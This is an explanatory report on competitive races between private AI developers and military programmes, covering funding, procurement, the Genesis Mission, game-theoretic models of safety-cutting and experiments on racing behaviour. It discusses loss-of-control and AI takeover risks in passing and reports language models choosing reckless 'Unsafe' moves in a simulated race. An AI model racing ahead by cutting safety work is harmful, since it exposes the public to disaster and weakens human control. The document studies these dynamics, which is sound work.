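# Races between privately funded AI projects and military programmes: rushed safety work, secrecy and concentrated power

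## Who is racing: private AI developers and military AI programmes

Private companies build almost all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and armed forces are among their keenest customers. This is odd for a technology with large military uses. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the state played a far larger part in developing nuclear weapons and space exploration. Private development of AI raises the question of what would happen if a private developer, perhaps one founded or controlled by a very rich person, raced a state's military programme to build a very powerful system.

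Two groups working on the same technology are racing if being first matters enough that each changes what it does in response to the other's progress. The usual prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time.

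A US agency that announces a "superintelligence" project may mean ordinary AI, because in September 2026 President Trump relabelled artificial intelligence in general as "Super intelligence". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, contrasts this use with the phrase's original meaning.

Critics of such a race fear that developers would rush and skimp on safety work (the testing, research and precautions that make an AI system less likely to cause serious harm or escape control). They also fear secrecy, because a project that hides its progress from rivals also hides its mistakes from outsiders who might catch them. Their third fear is concentrated power, because the winner might gain power that no court, legislature or other army could check. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes all three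 arguments, though about a hypothetical US government project.

Specialists disagree about whether speed is the danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the riskiest time is a long period before AGI in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks haste is itself the problem and that companies already cut corners because of it.

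### Three contests under one name

Kreps and her co-authors do not share a definition of the race either, and their editors cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five separate races between the United States and China alone. It helps to distinguish three situations involving private developers and armed forces, because the competitors and prizes differ.

The most literal one is a race to the same system: a private developer and a military programme each try to build, say, the first AGI. A military programme here means work to build, buy or adapt advanced AI that a state's armed forces or defence ministry direct and pay for. In the United States this race is hypothetical. It would need a Pentagon team training its own frontier model in competition with the companies, and no public account describes one. (A secret effort is conceivable, but the chips and electricity it would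 need are hard to hide.)

A struggle over control involves only one system. The developer built it, the state wants to use or command it, and they disagree about the terms. For example, the Pentagon and the developer Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over limits on military use. Arguments about who ends up with the power clearly apply to such disputes, but arguments about rushing do not automatically apply, because nobody is trying to finish first.

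The state could also settle such a struggle by absorbing the developers. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a single national project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. She describes a possible legal route through the Defense Production Act, which lets the president control the distribution of essential supplies and make companies accept defence contracts. If the government used the act aggressively enough, it might tie up so much computing power that nobody outside its project could train a frontier model. That would come close to nationalisation without the government formally taking over any company. She adds that the feasibility of this route is debatable, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

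Another race is between states, with private firms competing for one side or both. American officials already describe AI competition this way, and some of their policies fit the description. Export controls on AI chips, for instance, make little sense except as a response to a rival's progress. It is less clear what would count as winning. According to the US intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026, summarised in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. A country could pursue that aim through drones, exports and factory software without caring much about AGI.

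### Who pays for private development, and who controls it

A frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, data centres to house them, a great deal of electricity and highly paid researchers. Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a pace that would take a single run past a billion dollars by 2027. Beyond the final training run, developers also pay for failed experiments, staff and the machines that serve customers. Investors in Stargate, a private venture to build data centres and other AI infrastructure, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The AI Frontiers commentary compares that with roughly $30 billion, in inflation-adjusted dollars, for the whole Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs. Even the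 low end of the Stargate range is more than three times that amount, though the money has been promised, not spent.

With sums like these involved, none of the leading American developers relies on one person's fortune. But two large ones are each controlled by one person and funded by others.

Meta, which owns Facebook, is a listed company that pays for its AI mostly with advertising revenue. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes with a much smaller share of the stock. Meta reported about $72 billion of capital spending for 2025, much of it on data centres and servers. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it raised most of its money from outside investors, including a $20 billion round in January 2026. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI the following month. SpaceX also launches American military satellites, so it is awkward to describe it as a private developer racing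 against the military.

Jeff Bezos's Project Prometheus is closer to a personally financed laboratory. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that it had started with $6.2 billion, partly from Bezos, who runs it with the scientist Vik Bajaj. But it reportedly aims to build AI for engineering and manufacturing, in fields such as computers, cars and spacecraft, not a general model. Its starting sum is also less than a tenth of what Meta spent on capital projects in a year.

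Ownership is more dispersed elsewhere. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation and Microsoft each held a little over a quarter of the company, and employees and other investors held the rest. Anthropic has taken billions from Amazon and Google, which also supply its computing power. Google DeepMind draws on the revenue of its listed parent, Alphabet. Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos are thus the exceptions among private developers, though Musk's and Zuckerberg's projects are large enough to make one-man control a real question.

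### What the Pentagon builds and what it buys

The US Defense Department mostly buys its AI from private companies. In the summer of 2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts for "frontier AI projects" worth up to $200 million each, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks, including those for top-secret material. The list did not include Anthropic, which until then had been the only one of the department's original AI partners with models in classified work. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, explained that relying on any one partner would be "irresponsible".

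The department itself mainly builds the layer around other people's models. Its GenAI.mil platform, which opened in December 2025, gives service members and civilian staff access to commercial tools, and the department counted more than 1.3 million users after five months. Even the Maven Smart System, its best-known software for sifting intelligence and helping commanders choose targets, comes from a contractor, Palantir. The Pentagon presented the May agreements as a step towards an "AI-first fighting force", in line with the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described more routine uses. She told DefenseScoop that much of the department's work consists of printing briefing papers and filling out forms, and that the models could speed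 that up.

There is no agreed figure for the Pentagon's AI budget because the spending is spread across weapons, software and research programmes. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025. For fiscal 2026 it requested $13.4 billion under a new heading for autonomy, mostly for uncrewed aircraft. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a budget for building frontier models. Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* reports that total federal funding for AI research and development has levelled out at about $3.3 billion a year. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was more than twenty times that amount.

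The comparison is rough, because a company's data centres are not research grants and have many uses besides training new models. But the gap is so wide that better accounting would hardly close it. If paid in full, the four frontier contracts of 2025 would total $800 million, about four days of Meta's capital spending that year. A customer on that scale has much more influence through law, prestige and access to secret work than through its spending, and it cannot outspend its suppliers to build a frontier model unless Congress vastly increases its budget.

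### How the Chinese armed forces obtain AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's ruling Communist Party, also seems to rely on outside suppliers. The evidence here is patchier, and most of it in English comes from American organisations with their own views on the rivalry. Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at CSET examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts that the PLA awarded in 2020. They found that most of the suppliers were private technology companies, and estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The study predates the current generation of models, so it is a better guide to how the PLA buys AI than to how much it now spends.

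More recent accounts support this. The Cipher Brief describes a centralised system that lets the state bring civilian AI firms directly into military modernisation. It cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, which found DeepSeek's models in the PLA's effort to modernise its health care, a use far removed from weapons. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) devoted an annex of a joint report to another developer, Zhipu, and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. It also found that state policy and capital back the worldwide spread of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

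Chips are the tighter constraint. The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress created in 2000, devotes a chapter to China's attempt to control every layer of AI production, from silicon wafers to finished models. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays a CNBC report, the Commission found that the PLA is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military AI and that Chinese companies have accessed such chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. These findings show that the PLA is trying to obtain AI, but they do not establish whether it is trying to build AGI.

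In an interview with The Cipher Brief, the security specialist Carlos Perez warns that China also runs models it has not made public, so the gap between the two countries may be smaller or larger than it looks. According to the same article, armed forces take years to absorb new AI, so a lead of a few months in model quality may matter less to them than how quickly they can put a merely good model to use. This fits poorly with the idea of a race to a single system.

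### The call for a Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official American body, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

The recommendation is short, and its details are more modest than its headline. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and money to pay for them, though the recommendation doesn't specify how much. The defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top rating in a system that requires suppliers to fill certain government orders before all others. The recommendation also defines AGI loosely, as systems that are "as good as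 or better than" people in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second condition is closer to superintelligence.

Even the proposal that borrowed the Manhattan Project's name would have relied on private developers to build the AI. They would have raced on the state's behalf, with defence priority for their supplies, and the proposal would not have set up a military laboratory to compete with them.

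Congress had not publicly created such a programme by November 2026. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission itself moved on to other priorities, and its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins with a proposal to merge the agencies that enforce export controls and sanctions.

### Is the Genesis Mission that programme?

The nearest candidate is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) declares that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort comparable "in urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project. It puts the work under the Department of Energy, which descends from the Manhattan Project and runs the national laboratories.

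The resemblance weakens after the opening paragraph. The order never mentions AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to join its supercomputers, scientific data and robotic laboratories into one platform, to train models for particular sciences, and to build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to test hypotheses. It also calls for a list of at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion energy, critical materials and biotechnology. The department says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that coverage focuses too much on the AI: "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering."

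The Genesis Mission relies on private developers for frontier models, much as the Pentagon does. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a July 2026 demonstration in which researchers could choose an existing model through a shared gateway and start work without waiting for procurement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD are among the companies behind $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits for the mission, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026). By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described their field as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". In the new official vocabulary, this means AI for science, not a state project to build superintelligence.

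The funding also does not suggest a crash programme. The order set no defined budget, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*. A year later, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and industry $2.5 billion, much of it in computing and model access, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft proposed capping Genesis funding at about $467.8 million. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of funding was holding the mission back.

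A future administration that wanted a centralised AGI project could, however, build on the order, which provides for large-scale model training on federal machines and secure handling of classified data. It would still have to find the money, and either hire the researchers who now work for private developers or take over the companies that employ them.

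## Why a race makes developers cut safety work: the basic model

If a government funded a military programme to build AGI and a private developer refused to leave the field, both would have a reason to hurry. Hurrying is dangerous mainly if it leads them to cut safety work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models when that would happen. The model is short enough to follow by hand, and its simplifications are easy to see.

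### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. Capability covers everything that makes a team fast except recklessness. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to companies, defines it as how quickly a firm could develop the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions.

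Each team then picks a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the model subtracts s from the team's capability, c, and the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so a winner that chose s = 0.8 has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk, because their systems arrive too late.

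A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. Enmity ranges from 0, where a rival's success is as good as the team's own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would mean that a team preferred a disaster to a rival's success.

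The remaining step is to find a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. Teams might slide into one gradually, each trimming its precautions a little in answer to the others. In the simplest case no team knows any capability, even its own. That sounds strange, but Armstrong and colleagues thought it close to real life: research groups know what resources they have, but they don't know how hard AI is or which route leads there. (They also solved versions in which teams know their own capability or everyone's, and found both more dangerous.)

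If every team has the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average, and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the probability that its AI fails is now higher by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

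The team stops cutting where the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(en)

whenever µ is smaller than en. If µ is at least en, the gain never exceeds the cost, even at total safety, so every team chooses s = 1. Either way, the chance of disaster is 1 − s.

Two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at total safety. If one gives up a percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. The better odds add 0.01 to its expected payoff and the added risk of disaster subtracts only 0.005, so it makes the cut, and its rival has the same reason to follow. They stop at s = 0.5, where a team would lose as much as it gained by giving up another point. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all victories now end in disaster, so each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

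### What raises and lowers the risk

With µ fixed at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | e = 0.5 | e = 0.6 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 80% |

Risk rises steeply with enmity. Two teams that each regard the other's victory as a catastrophe run a 50% risk, but if they mind half as much, they run none. A private developer that lost to its own country's military would probably still have customers, courts and a government it could lobby, so its enmity might be well below 1. Losing to a foreign army could be much worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competing states, uses a similar quantity to separate a cooperative race from one whose loser faces geopolitical subordination. A company could therefore take much greater risks when racing a foreign military than when racing its own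 country's, even with the same technology.

That is only a tendency. An owner who expects the state to seize the company, or who wants personal control of the most powerful AI, could have very high enmity towards a military programme at home. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Enmity doesn't have to be extreme to produce a risk that high, since in the two-team case a level of about 0.56 is enough for a 10% risk. Nobody knows how to measure enmity, so the percentages can help compare situations but are useless as forecasts.

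A third team at e = 1 raises the risk from 50% to 67%, even though nobody has become more hostile. A team is harmed by its own recklessness only if it wins, and the third team cuts each team's chance of winning from one in two to one in three. So if a private developer were already racing a foreign military, and its own government then started a separate programme, the model predicts that every team would take less care. If the government bought the developer's systems instead, as the Pentagon mostly does, there would still be two teams. For this reason, Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge.

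The last quantity, µ, measures how much skill and resources matter compared with cutting corners. At µ = 2, even two teams with maximum enmity take no risk, because shortcuts gain them too little. Near µ = 0, nobody takes any precautions. If the winner is whoever has the most chips and electricity, a poorly equipped army won't win by skipping a month of tests. Skipping them might be enough if the final step is a single idea that several groups have already had, and the winner is whoever runs an untested system first. Armstrong and colleagues saw few ways to change µ, beyond favouring lines of research in which risk-taking brings little reward.

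### When the rivals are not alike

The model gives every team the same enmity and the same odds, so it doesn't fit a race between a company and an army well. The two differ in their aims, their money and what happens to them after a failure, and a side that expects to survive its own failures has less reason to prevent them. A serious accident could bankrupt a company, while a military programme has no customers to lose and secrecy rules may hide its mistakes. But armed forces also have long experience of testing dangerous equipment, and they have no investors waiting for a product.

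Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but don't solve it. Their reasoning still applies when two teams have different levels of enmity. In an example with µ = 1, a military programme has an enmity of 1 and a company has an enmity of 0.5. If each side weighs its own gains against its own losses, the military programme settles at a safety level of about 0.68 and the company at about 0.78. The chance of disaster is about 28%, whereas the company would have taken no risk against a rival whose enmity was also 0.5. The military programme wins about 60% of the time, only because it cuts more safety work.

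The model is harder to apply to teams of unequal strength. It allows one team to be much more capable than another, but in the simplest case no team knows who is ahead. Real competitors often have a fair idea. An American military programme that tried to train its own frontier model today would know from the gap in spending alone that it was starting far behind.

### When the side that is behind takes the gamble

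Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled when rival states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. In their model, this depends on how hostile the rivals are and how far behind the weaker one is. If hostility is moderate, or the trailing state isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the trailing state is close to the leader's level, it cuts corners in a gamble to gain the advantage.

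Simple arithmetic with the 2013 model's payoffs shows why it takes both. Suppose the weaker side is certain to lose if it waits, and then gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If it deploys now, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. Otherwise the leader wins and the weaker side again gets 1 − e. Deploying is better if e is greater than d/(p + d). With a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of disaster, an enmity of just over 0.25 is enough. If the chance of winning is only 5%, the enmity has to exceed 0.67. A side that still hopes to catch up has more reason to wait, which raises both thresholds.

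This is mildly reassuring about a military programme that starts from nothing, because it would be too far behind to gain much by taking risks with safety. A foreign military with models almost as good as the leader's is more worrying, and so is a private developer that has just fallen behind a state project and expects to be shut out of the field.

The model also implies that keeping a rival behind can make the race more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues find that when hostility is high and the rival is already close, the shared risk falls if the rival catches up, because it no longer needs to take risks to compete. When hostility is moderate or the rival is far behind, catching up raises the shared risk. A government would therefore have to know which case it was in before it could tell whether slowing its rival made anyone safer, and estimates of a foreign military's AI are poor.

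Better safety techniques don't always help. If both sides are refusing to use the riskiest version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer may persuade them to use it. For example, an army that would never deploy a system with a 20% chance of disaster might well deploy one with a 5% chance. Stafford and colleagues find that this reaction, called risk compensation, can weaken or even reverse the benefit of better safety techniques.

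### When speeding up looks like the best choice

The 2013 model assumes that everyone is in the race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when a competitor would choose to race at all. All three work at RAND, an American policy research organisation. In their model, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If they choose the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI or a war.

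When both countries go slowly, each can expect the average of A and B. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, accelerating is the best choice whatever the other country does. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title, because both countries then accelerate, return to a 0.5 chance of coming first, and end up worse off by c than if neither had accelerated.

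If c, the weight each side gives the danger, is larger than the gain from accelerating alone, there are two stable outcomes: both sides hold back or both accelerate. Neither side wants to accelerate while the other holds back, or to hold back while the other accelerates. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, accelerating alone gains 0.2 × 80 = 16. Both sides therefore race if c is 10, but mutual restraint is possible if c is 25.

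The outcome depends on what the competitors believe. A defence ministry that expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower or dictate to all rivals, would put A far above B. Doubling the difference in the example from 80 to 160 raises the gain to 32, which exceeds the danger of 25, so the race resumes even if the technology is no riskier or safer than before.

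The model assumes that once one country accelerates, both incur the whole of c. The other country then avoids none of it by staying careful, so it might as well accelerate too. This assumption is debatable, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two hasty projects could be more dangerous than one. If the second project added more than 16 to c in the example, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival were racing.

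Companies aren't separate players in this model. Abraham and colleagues assume that each government steers its country's firms, and that both countries see the same benefits and risks. In a race between a private developer and a military programme, each side would need its own values for A, B and c. For B, the outcome of losing, the company might still make a decent living as a supplier, while the military might face permanent inferiority if a foreign firm won. But each side would still respond to an accelerating rival by accelerating too, so it is enough for one side to overestimate the prize for a race to start.

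A commentary in Lawfare objects to this whole account, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer whatever the leader learns, so racing ahead often speeds them up. In the RAND model's terms, such copying raises B towards A and makes speed less valuable. But some incentive to race remains if even a few months' lead matters to an army, or if the people in charge think it does.

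Abraham and colleagues go part of the way to meeting the point about the finish line with a second version, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that a round passes without AGI, C the interim return when both go slowly, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country has to settle on one pace in advance, restraint is stable when

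((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

In the example with c = 10, racing was worth a net 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, slow development has to earn only about 0.67 more per round than accelerating for restraint to hold. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more. Believing that AGI is close therefore makes restraint much harder. Restraint is probably harder still for a company that sells its models, because faster releases tend to bring in more revenue straight away, and when they do, C starts out smaller than F.

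### More competitors sharing the same resources

Both the RAND researchers and Armstrong and colleagues treat safety as a single decision about pace or precautions. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which makes them more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, so AGI comes sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

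Whether a new military programme would have this effect depends on where its resources came from. A programme that took chips and researchers from existing developers would divide the same resources among more competitors, while one with new money would increase the total. In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI forward. According to an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, more resources can also make AGI safer when there are only a few competitors, because each then has room to pursue safety alongside speed.

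In the model, reaching AGI has a positive expected value for firms if the market is small enough. Beyond a critical number of competitors, the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. As Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris article, a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This would help explain why the leaders of some AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it. They may also be exaggerating its power in order to attract investors, which the model can't rule out.

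Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that put safety before speed could lead private developers to take more care as well. A military programme launched because a rival seemed to be getting ahead would be unlikely to do so. Even if its managers meant to be careful, this would influence private developers only if they believed it, and a secret programme has few ways to convince them.

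### If an unsafe system is useless, why build one?

A sceptic might say that all these models assume a false choice between safety and winning, because an AI that doesn't do what its owner wants is a bad product and an even worse weapon. On this view, anyone who wants to win should also want their AI to be safe.

In the 2013 model, a team whose AI causes a disaster gets 0, the worst possible result, so every team has a reason to be careful. Teams still cut safety work because losing the race is also bad. At e = 1, a team that loses gets nothing even if everything goes well, so it accepts some risk of disaster to improve its odds of winning. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that self-interest is an even weaker restraint where much of the harm falls on others, because each developer then bears only part of the hazard its speed adds.

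The sceptic also argues that safety work often makes a system better, and much of it does. A company will fix a model that ignores instructions because customers notice, and a commander will refuse targeting software that keeps confusing trucks with tanks. Developers in a race are unlikely to cut such work, and the formula c − s doesn't describe it correctly. They are most likely to cut work on failures that are rare or that appear only after the system is in wide use. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calls safety a tax on capability and gives ability checks and staged deployments as examples. These take time, and when they find nothing wrong, the buyer receives the same product later.

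Some of the harm from skipping safety work falls on the developer that skipped it. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which participants who skip safety procedures save money and move faster, but bear the risk themselves. A developer in that position still has a reason to skip them, but only if the gain in speed is large enough relative to the risk.

If the danger is great enough, self-interest might even stop the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted in August 2026, compares how good winning would be with how bad a disaster that kills everyone would be. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side wants to build alone once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If the disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the chance has to pass 50%. As in the second case of the RAND model, an agreement to hold off would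 then be stable as long as each side could check on the other.

According to the essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both publicly put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, yet their companies are still building AI. This fits the essay's model, in which a developer whose rival is already building does better to join in unless disaster is certain.

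## Evidence that competition leads to rushing

Formal models can explain why competitors might cut safety work, but they can't establish that anyone does. Researchers can't rerun the real race without a rival for comparison, so they have studied volunteers playing games for small sums and role-players pretending to run companies and governments. There is also evidence from real decisions by developers and armed forces, who explained some of them by pointing to their competitors.

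### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired online volunteers as rival companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Players chose at the same time and then saw each other's choice. After each round from the fifth on, there was a 20% chance that the race would end, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The player whose company was further ahead at the end won 100 units of the experiment's currency, and tied players got 50 each.

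A player's final risk of a setback was a set maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, so someone in the 60% group who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% risk. Only the winner, or either player after a tie, could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race.

Players also earned a little in each round. Two Safe players got 1 unit each and two Unsafe players got 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. With an average race of nine rounds, these rules give the following average earnings:

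| Maximum risk | Each player, if both are always Safe | Each player, if both are always Unsafe | A player who is always Unsafe against a rival who is always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

At the lowest risk level there is hardly a dilemma, because two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones. At the higher levels two reckless players do very badly, and even a player who beats a careful rival by choosing Unsafe every time earns less on average than in a safe tie. But choosing Unsafe in just one round is enough to take the whole prize from a rival who is always Safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that one round carries a risk of only 10% and raises average earnings from 59 to about 99. Players are therefore tempted to be slightly less careful than their rivals, much as in the basic model of Armstrong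 and colleagues.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, recording them before collecting the data so that they couldn't present a chance pattern as a prediction. They expected more Safe choices at a maximum of 90% than at 60%. They also expected a player's appetite for risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. But the 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically, and appetite for risk had no significant effect.

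They added the 10% group later, after noticing that players weren't behaving as their theory had predicted. This group chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two. (The caption of one chart gives the opposite direction, but the effect sizes and the discussion agree on this one.)

The result in the paper's title came from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high when the rival had just chosen it. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later, though that link was weaker.

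The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out first-round choices. When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, a larger lead was instead associated with higher odds of choosing Unsafe. In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the associations with the rival's last move and with race position were both in the expected direction but narrowly missed significance.

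A more basic problem is that every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the danger but not the competition, so they can't say how many people would have chosen Unsafe without one. At the two higher risk levels, a lone player who was sure of the prize would have lost money on average by choosing Unsafe, which suggests that the competition mattered. But some players may have chosen Unsafe because they misread the rules or clicked carelessly. Over the first five rounds, players chose it 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random choice.

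Some players who copied a reckless rival may have been retaliating rather than acting out of fear, since people in repeated games often return like for like. The difference would matter in a real race, because retaliation should stop once the rival behaves well, whereas someone afraid of losing might stay reckless.

The setting also leaves out harm to others, since a setback harmed only the player who took the risk. Real developers would bear only part of the damage, so they might be less careful than these players. On the other hand, they have regulators, reputations and much more time to think.

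### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the experiment with AI language models as the players. Each of seven commercial models played the two-company game against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time. The rate was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54% was close to the human figure, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

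With the same rules and the same prize, some of these players were mostly careful and others mostly reckless, so a race alone doesn't determine how players behave. Pham and colleagues tested several models with six descriptions of the company's executive, ranging from very cautious to very keen on risk. Each of these models chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the boldest description than under the most cautious one. Among the human volunteers, by contrast, measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

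Comparing races with three, four and five players roughly tests the prediction that more competitors means less care. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time in all three cases. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players, but the payoffs also changed with that number, so these results don't refute the prediction.

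It's doubtful whether all the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of only one model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven that played. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move changed the state of the race in only 22% of tests and calculated expected earnings correctly in 17%. The seven may have done better, but without a test nobody knows whether they were weighing risks or reacting to words such as "safe", so their choices are weak evidence of what a company's board would do.

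### Role-players in a simulated race

Role-playing exercises come closer to the politics of a real race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which four teams compete to develop AI as disruptive as farming or the steam engine. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, the teams decide where to put their research effort and choose other actions, such as hiring researchers or hacking a rival. They can keep moves secret. A facilitator works out the consequences, often by rolling dice.

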